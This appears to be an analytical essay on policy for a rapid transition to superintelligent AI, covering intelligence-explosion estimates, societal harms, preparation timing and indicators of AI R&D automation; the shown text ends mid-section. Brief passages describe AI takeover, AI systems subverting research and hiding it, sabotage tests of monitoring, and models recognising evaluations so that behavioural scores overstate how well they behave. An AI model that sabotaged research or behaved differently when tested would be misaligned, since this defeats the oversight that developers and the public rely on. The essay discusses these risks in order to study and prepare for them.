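# Reducing the harms of a rapid transition to superintelligent AI

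## What a rapid transition to superintelligence is, and what harm it could do

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. No existing system fits that description, although current models surpass people at many separate tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes a superintelligent system as one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that beats everyone at Go does not count, because it is skilled only at Go.

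Moving from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take decades, or it might take months if AI systems do the research that improves AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI doing AI research speeds up progress so much that years of advances arrive in months or less. The transition period begins when AI can replace most human researchers and ends when superintelligence is established.

A rapid transition could harm people even if every AI system did exactly what its operators intended. Workers could lose jobs faster than they find new ones, a few firms or officials could gain power that nobody can check, and governments could enter wars unintentionally. Societies that adapted to large technological changes in the past usually had decades to write laws, retrain workers and correct mistakes. Whether they would have that long again depends on how much AI can speed up AI research.

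### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in software. AI systems take over tasks in AI research and development (R&D), such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. A company can run many copies of a system at once, so its effective research workforce grows. That workforce finds better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways to run models. The next generation of systems is more capable or cheaper, which enlarges the workforce again. Better chips would help too, but chip factories take years to build, while a company can use an improved model almost immediately.

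AI systems could do the work of millions of human researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. OpenAI alone has enough computing power ("compute") to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A model produces about 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI's compute could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. It assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's.

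A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns to research effort, written *r*, are roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, each improvement adds too few automated researchers to offset the growing difficulty of the next, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and it accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1.

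The condition follows from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Putting that into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, and *r* is λ divided by β.

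Chan and colleagues take their numbers from Ho and Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research to produce central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

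That calculation is much less certain than its arithmetic suggests. The 90% intervals around the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill had to use the number of published authors as a stand-in for research labour. Compute also grew quickly throughout the period they studied, and some of the gains they credit to software may have come from the extra hardware, which would make *r* look too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out the improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, which would make *r* look too low. The year and a half begins only when AI does all the research, a point no company has reached. Eventually *r* must also drop below 1 as software nears physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

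### What could slow it down

Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues consider, and the only one that *r* captures.

Another limit is the supply of compute and data. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments predict what will work at large scale, compute limits progress less. It is not clear from the evidence which is true. The stock of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models now learn mathematics and programming largely from their own attempts, which a computer can check, but there is no similarly quick way to check attempts in biology.

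Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a process can move only as fast as its slowest step. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became the constraint once its Claude models were writing most of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Finally, some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and adding a million researchers would not by itself shorten it. Companies can work around this by repeatedly improving one model between runs, or by finding training methods that need less computation, but it is unclear how much either approach can help.

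### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the effects of an intelligence explosion would spread beyond AI laboratories. Worldwide research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's share of research effort is still small, but once it rivals the human share, growth in the total will jump towards the AI rate. They expect this to bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

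To show what that would be like, they replay the last century at ten times the speed. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a different and far riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

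Human thought does not speed up along with technology, so faster technological change gives people less time to understand and respond to each development. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions add their own delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Superintelligent advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and act on it.

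The weak step in this argument is the claim that more cognitive labour would speed up technology. Drug trials need patients and particle physics needs accelerators, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such fields would speed up much less than mathematics or computer science. Chan and colleagues go further and allow that even generally superhuman AI might not accelerate technology by much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

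### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor base their position on delays of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the social and economic effects of AI will take decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on speed: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the slow process by which people and firms change how they work.

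Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. That required new buildings, new ways of organising work and different hiring and training, which industries could only discover by experiment.

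AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much driving each version could do. Even the quick spread of chatbots looks slower when measured by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

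Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that institutions move slowly, and the main disagreement is over what this slowness does. Narayanan and Kapoor think it protects society by delaying AI's effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the effects will arrive anyway and society will be slow to respond.

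The argument that AI will spread slowly is much stronger for economic harms than for harms to security or political power. Mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to reorganise, which can be slow, as it was with electrification, but a cyberattack requires only one capable group. A company that uses its best model for its own research has also already deployed it, even if no customer has changed their habits.

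### The evidence from 2026

By Anthropic's count, AI systems completed 1% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues take these figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published voluntarily. They also report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

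These measures show who does the work, not how quickly it produces better models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, gives some reasons why the two differ in a July note. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI reports using AI assistance in nearly all parts of the company, and Google in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement includes a rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

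The most direct measurement of the pace so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the present acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes the limits of this evidence. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. They could not have established the acceleration from public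 models either. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on those models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of the pace of AI progress implies far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Better models come from larger training runs as well as better software, so software progress must have sped up by perhaps two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up in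 labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Friction therefore limits the gains considerably, since on these assumptions ten times the labour yields only twice the progress.

Evidence from outside the laboratories is mixed. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that they could not yet do so. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the newer models tested met the group's standard for an employee either. Yet near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology, as Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief*. High prices and the need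 to redesign factories both slowed electrification, and cheaper AI removes only the first kind of obstacle.

The evidence supports acceleration in at least one leading company but does not yet show an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level that would trigger one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such a scenario is. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still concluded that it warrants preparation now. That seems right, because estimates of *r*, though uncertain, centre on values above 1.

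### The harms

Chan and colleagues describe three groups of risks from an intelligence explosion: AI capabilities could advance faster than society can steer them and adapt, people could lose oversight and control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. Loss of control is a grave danger, but all the harms described below could occur without it.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) distinguishes three categories that help sort these harms: turbulence, concentration and permutation. The paper claims only that extreme forms of these are more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that any of them will happen.

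Turbulence means losses from change that happens faster than institutions can adapt. Agreements weaken because the circumstances that made them sensible no longer hold. Legislatures rush through bad laws, or pass good ones that are already out of date. Long-term planning fails, whether by a ministry or by a student choosing a profession. The problem is worse between states, because international institutions are weaker and new treaties take years or decades to negotiate. Turbulence includes most of what people would experience as social disruption, such as job losses that come faster than workers can retrain.

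Rapid change can also leave defences lagging behind threats. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, and the two may keep pace. In biology, defence is more likely to lag. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Concentration means that wealth or power becomes more unequally distributed. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so if AI replaces labour and a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, inequality rises even if nobody behaves badly. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a lead that no rival can close. Automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of wider elites or the public,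 leaving its members free to take more for themselves.

Chan and colleagues explain why ordinary safeguards might fail against such an advantage. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can plan and act far better than the others. A small group with secret access to the most advanced systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. As machines take over the functions of the state, a would-be ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people. But institutions would have more time to respond if capable models spread quickly to many users, or if superhuman ability arrived in narrow fields long before it became general.

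Permutation is a reshuffling in which present wealth or power no longer predicts future wealth or power. It need not increase inequality, because the distribution could stay the same while people change places within it. Some firms and workers turn out to have the right skills or make a lucky bet, while others see their training and investments lose value. Someone who starts with nothing might welcome this. But Bostrom and colleagues remark that people who favour redistribution usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, rather than a few of the poor swapping places with the rich.

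Permutation is another source of social disruption for individuals. Among states, it is a source of instability and combines with concentration. A country with a modest lead in military technology could use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who see this coming have a motive to threaten or attack first. An investor who fears a reshuffling can diversify, although some of the best assets are not for sale and prices may move too fast. A government has fewer ways to protect its military position. While it is still strong, it can try to bargain for a stable arrangement, or it can fight.

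## Deciding which harms to prepare for in advance

The strongest reason to put off preparing for these harms is that superintelligence might deal with them far better than people can now. If it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, people could ask it to design a tax system or draft a treaty, and today's attempts would look crude by comparison. If it is badly misaligned, it will take control, and earlier work on unemployment or inequality will help nobody. Either way, only early work on alignment matters.

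MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and accept part of it. Chemists who search by hand for new drugs today are useful only until AI can search much faster. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late in the transition, so preparing for it now would achieve little beyond having a few people who understand it.

The philosopher Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one safeguard may find that it addressed the wrong risk, or that waiting for better tools would have made the job easy. Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific problem has less than a tenth of the expected value when done early as when done later.

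That figure is a guess, and Ord made it when experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040, so "later" meant decades later. He also thought some early work could be worth ten times as much as late work. Training people, building organisations and correcting a wrong course bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. Some work also has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

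### Where waiting fails

The case for waiting doesn't account for who controls an aligned system. During an intelligence explosion, a small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country or an AI company. The group would control any superintelligence built afterwards, and would have no reason to use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of a takeover by AI, because AI can seize power more easily when it is helping people who already have some. AI that can distort public debate may also arrive before AI that can help govern its use.

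Waiting also fails when people are setting precedents now. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Other measures take a long time. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Political leaders and chief executives also serve for years, so the people in office at the start of a short transition would mostly be the ones managing it. If they have not learned the basics by then, they may have no time to catch up.

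Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals who each fear losing may agree to share the gains from superintelligence, but once one of them has it, the winner has little reason to share.

One reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that nobody has established that superintelligence can be aligned. This objection weakens the case for waiting more than the case for preparing, because waiting makes sense only if an aligned superintelligence eventually arrives to help.

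### Comparing lead time with warning time

Most of these conditions depend on how two periods compare. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to set up. Warning time is how long passes between the first reliable sign of a harm and the harm itself. If lead time is longer, anyone who waits for the sign will act too late, so preparation has to start now. If it is shorter, waiting does little harm and lets people fit the measure to the actual problem. For precedents and bargains, the deadline is when the opportunity closes, which may be long before any harm.

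The table applies this test to five measures. The treaty's lead time and both figures for the patch come from published data and estimates, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Lead time | Warning time | What to do before any warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | One year to more than ten | Perhaps one to two years | Draft terms and develop ways to check compliance |
| Benefit payment system | Months with up-to-date records of who should be paid, years without them | Months, as job losses appear in employment data | Build and test the system, but set the amounts later |
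| Vaccine production | About a year for a new vaccine, longer if it needs new factories | Weeks to months | Keep factories and trial sites ready |
| Software patch | 43 days (median time to patch fully) | Minus 7 days (average) | Speed up installation and protect backups |
| Constitutional safeguard | Years | Possibly none | Adopt the safeguard itself |

The time it takes to bring a treaty into force varies widely. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that discussions of an arms trade treaty began around 2000 but intensive negotiations took place only in 2012 and 2013. Countries then have to ratify what they have signed. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* shows that the time between a treaty's adoption and its taking legal effect ranges from about nine months for the Convention on the Rights of the Child to nine years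 for the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

Governments might reach an agreement on AI faster if they were frightened. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, an online essay about treaties on AI development, gives a first estimate of one to two years for negotiations, but its author defers to the researcher Oliver Guest, who estimates about four. Even one to two years may be too slow, because Chan and colleagues' central figures imply that AI progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research.

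The software patch has a negative warning time. Attackers now exploit the average flaw about seven days before a patch for it exists, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, puts the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would typically have finished before attacks began in 2018, but would now finish about seven weeks after they began.

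Nobody can write a patch for a flaw that nobody has found, so when the warning time is negative, organisations need to prepare in other ways. They can practise installing patches quickly, which still helps because some attackers use a flaw only after its patch is released. Help Net Security describes a case in which at least two groups used a flaw before the patch came out and three more did so afterwards. Organisations can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the main network and storing them in a form that intruders cannot alter, because ransomware groups now try to destroy a victim's means of recovery.

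Most measures have slow parts and quick parts, and only the slow parts need to start early. A government might need two years to build a payment system but only a week to decide how much to pay. Estimates of how early to start also need a margin for error, since the first sign of trouble may be ambiguous and officials may argue about it for months.

The lead-time test only identifies decisions that cannot wait, so a measure can pass it and still not be worth its cost. If preparation costs *C* and would prevent a loss *S* that has probability *p*, it is worth paying for when *pS* is greater than *C*. For example, a standby system that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of losses is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 2%.

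### Why physical measures lag behind digital threats

AI speeds up reasoning more than experiments, so it will shorten some lead times more than others. This could leave defenders much further behind attackers, even if both have the same AI. Suppose a vaccine takes twelve months, four for research and eight for trials, manufacturing and distribution. If AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the vaccine would still take 8.4 months, while a cyberattack that took twelve months of pure research would take about five weeks.

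Copying widens the gap, because attackers can send a working program to a million computers at almost no cost, while vaccines have to be delivered dose by dose. Automation has already sped up digital attacks. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that by 2025 the median had fallen to 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Little of this drop was due to AI, since Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

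Digital defences are also slow to take effect when people have to put them in place. A hospital, for example, must test a patch and find a time when it can switch off the machines that need it. Even if AI wrote patches within minutes, much of the 43 days could remain. Measures that depend on factories, trials or many separate organisations should therefore start earliest.

### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

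A simple model shows why rivals might agree to share the future, and why they might agree only early on. Suppose that two countries are racing to superintelligence and that, without an agreement, the winner will control everything. Both are averse to risk, and each values a share *x* of the future at √*x*. The whole future is then worth 1, and a fifth of it is worth √0.2, or about 0.447, which is almost half as much.

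They consider a deal in which the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%. The winner's share is worth √0.8, or 0.894. For a country that expects to win with probability *q*, the two options are worth:

- with the deal: 0.894*q* + 0.447(1 − *q*) = 0.447 + 0.447*q*
- without it: 1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*

The country accepts the deal as long as 0.447 + 0.447*q* is greater than *q*, which holds until it is about 81% sure of winning. In an even race, the deal is worth 0.67 to each side and the gamble only 0.5. Both sides must agree, so the deal is possible as long as each puts its own chance of winning below about 81%. After the race, the winner would rather keep everything, which is worth 1, than share, which is worth 0.894.

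These numbers are illustrative, and they depend heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. If each country values a share *x* of the future at *x* to the power 0.75, the highest chance of winning at which it would still accept the deal falls from 81% to 66%. At a power of 0.9, it is 56%. A country that is indifferent to risk values half the future at half the whole, so it accepts only if its chance of winning is below 50%. Two such countries that agree about the odds can never both gain from the deal. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. At a power of 0.75, two evenly matched rivals who each believe they have a 70% chance of winning will both refuse a deal that would benefit them both.

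Economists usually find that people are more risk-averse than √*x* implies. On the standard scale, √*x* has a value of 0.5, while MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1 and that US cost-benefit guidelines assume 1.4. At 1 or above, the model treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so a country would accept the deal unless it was certain to win. But those figures describe how people value their own income, and a leader who wants supremacy for its own sake may place little value on a fifth of the future.

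The harder problem is making the winner keep its word, which is a matter for agreements between states. Even a weak promise might help a little. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that the US Congress pass a bill of promises to other nations, such as a promise not to use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty, on the grounds that this would make the US somewhat more likely to act as promised.

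The same reasoning applies within a country, where courts and elections already help enforce promises. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that control, those people will have more reason and more power to resist limits on it. This is why the table lists the warning time for a constitutional safeguard as possibly zero.

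### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to search for possible preparations. It defines adaptation as reducing the damage that a given AI capability does, rather than preventing the capability or restricting access to it.

They think societies will rely more on adaptation over time, because restrictions get harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By one estimate they cite, 29 organisations have trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from downloadable models. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical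 students as well as to terrorists.

Harm from AI follows a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write convincing personal emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. Adaptation can break the chain at the dangerous use, the initial harm, or the wider effects.

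- **Avoid** the dangerous use. The company can make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter the attempt.
- **Defend** against the initial harm once the emails arrive. The company can train staff to recognise them, and can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** the effects if the thief gets in. False documents planted on the company's servers would mislead the buyer. The government could also discourage engineers from going to work for that buyer, who may need their know-how to make use of the designs.

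These measures take different amounts of time to put in place. A company can take down a staff directory in an afternoon, while an international agreement to prosecute cybercriminals may take years, so it makes sense to apply the test to each measure separately rather than to the threat as a whole.

The framework produces ideas without ranking them, and Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples. It also makes remedy look more dependable than it is, because some harms make remedy difficult or impossible. A sudden loss of jobs could cause political instability that is harder to deal with than the original job losses, and a group that has seized a government will not compensate its victims. For harms like these, most of the effort has to go into avoidance and defence, even if a remedy looks easier.

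Adapting also takes repeated attempts. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If AI capabilities change faster than a society can complete one cycle, the problems will keep changing before its responses are finished.

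### Rules written too early

People who start early may prepare for the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home taping. Personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. A poor rule is also hard to remove, because regulatory systems tend to stay on the path they started on. A commentary in Lawfare calls premature regulation more damaging than continued study.

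A more general version of the argument comes from finance. A company that can postpone an investment until it knows more about the market has what economists call a real option, and this freedom to wait is worth money. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies this idea to AI laws and argues that when technology changes faster than the law, legislators often do better to wait and see where problems appear than to rush to catch up.

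Adopting a measure early also achieves little if the next government cancels it or nobody carries it out. President Biden's successor cancelled his 2023 order on AI. Companies' compliance with their voluntary commitments to the White House averaged 53% in an assessment cited by AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University.

The real-options argument is right about detailed rules, but it works only if governments will still be able to regulate later. Winter and Bullock point out that it takes years to hire experts, set up secure ways to test models and draft flexible legal powers. A government that has done none of this cannot regulate well when it needs to. They propose that governments build the capacity to regulate now and hold back from restrictive rules until the need is clear. The first steps would be to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report on their work and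 recruit technical staff. Bullock (2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an early success, with ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

Bullock concedes that libertarians may worry that a government given more capacity will find unnecessary uses for it. His and Winter's proposal to build capacity first works when the content of a rule can wait, but it does not address some protections that people must commit to before they know who will gain. A legislature with excellent staff is still unprepared for an abuse of emergency powers if those powers have no limits. Constitutional safeguards are therefore an exception to building capacity first. Later laws can supply the technical details, but the basic limits on power have to come early.

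### If the transition is slow

Preparation might also be wasted if the transition takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Nobody can settle that dispute yet, and waiting until someone can would be a bet on a slow transition. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI with transformative effects, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it will stay quiet just because that is more likely.

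Many measures are useful whichever view of AI's future is right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. The two groups disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years, but all five people want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check AI systems, governments to build technical expertise, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

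Several of the measures in the table would help however fast the transition is, because they deal with problems that already exist. Faster software patching would prevent break-ins this year. A payment system that can reach everyone quickly is useful in an ordinary recession, and spare vaccine capacity in a natural pandemic. Limits on emergency powers protect people from ambitious politicians, even those without AI.

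Other measures are bets on speed:

- **Measures that pay off mainly if the transition is fast.** A treaty to divide the gains from superintelligence is of little use if no one is about to build it. Specialised offices for monitoring frontier AI would also be mostly redundant if progress stalled, as Winter and Bullock admit of their own proposals.
- **Measures that pay off mainly if it is slow.** Founding a research field or putting students through doctorates can bring large returns, but only after years.
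- **Measures that may pay off in neither case.** Detailed technical rules for today's models will soon be out of date if AI changes quickly, and may burden harmless products for years if it does not.

A government that tries to prepare for every harm will finish little, because expert staff and legislators' attention are scarce, even if money may be plentiful. Given these limits, Winter and Bullock are too generous in supporting funding for almost any measure likely to do more good than harm, even one with a 95% chance of being wasted, on the grounds that so much is at stake. A government should start with measures that take a long time to put in place and are useful at any speed of transition. It should then add measures that would help only in a fast transition, if they are easy to take now and impossible later. The clearest example is a promise to share power, which is easy to draft now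 but may not be possible to agree on later.

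## Detecting the transition early and readying governments to act

Waiting for a warning works only if someone is watching for it and knows how to respond. An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a few companies, because they use their newest systems in their own research before outsiders see them. To notice it, a government needs good indicators and a legal right to the data behind them. To respond in time, it also needs triggers, which are measurable events, agreed beforehand, that put prepared measures into effect.

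### Signs inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators to track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still have enough oversight. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

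This gap can widen even if a company keeps all its checks. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments each day, so there is more to review. Meanwhile, employees who have stopped writing code gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. AI can also narrow the gap, because it leaves extensive logs and a company can monitor it continuously in ways that human employees would not accept.

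| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | A rise suggests that machines are replacing labour | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| Number of researchers in each team | A fall suggests automation, and leaves fewer people to check the work | Companies also cut teams for other reasons |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | A large, sustained fall suggests faster progress | It does not show how much the best score has improved |
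| AI involvement in major decisions | A rise makes AI errors more costly | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A rise means that the company needs more oversight | Systems may hide their attempts |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | A longer list suggests more automation | The list does not show how often AI takes them |

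These indicators are most useful together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

Test scores are the easiest data to collect, but they are a weak guide to how close full automation is. Most tests cover software engineering tasks with clear goals, whereas real research projects are long and often have vague goals. Models also outgrow tests quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the limit of every cybersecurity test Anthropic had. And because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, good scores on tests of behaviour may overstate how well they normally behave.

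Two other methods would provide better evidence but take more work. In one proposed experiment, a company builds an isolated copy of its research systems, instructs an AI to sabotage the work there, and counts how often its normal monitoring catches the sabotage. A company can also take a random sample of AI-written code and record what kind of review each piece had, what defects it contained, and when they were found. Chan and colleagues rate both methods as hard to carry out, mainly because companies would have to build new systems.

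Even good measurements do not establish what level is dangerous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research but has not set a threshold that would trigger limits. The figures also do not show whether staff understand the work they approve.

### Signs in the economy

Governments can collect economic data without help from AI companies, but it is hard to know which numbers will change first. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) addresses this with a model of how people and AI systems form firms.

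Their simplest example has 14 people. Six are coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six are writers with the opposite scores, and two are coordinators who are poor at both but help others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores *a* and *b* on the two skills:

competence = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

This formula gives a low score when either skill is weak. A coder working alone scores 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and so scores 5. When all 14 people work in mixed firms, the specialists earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41.

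The next case is an AI that is only as good as the average person working alone, but that anyone can copy for the price of the compute. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the model, reports that all 14 people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall by 30%, to 2.90, and the coordinators' by 46%, to 1.30. Their wages had included a premium for scarce skills, and cheap copies of the AI remove that scarcity.

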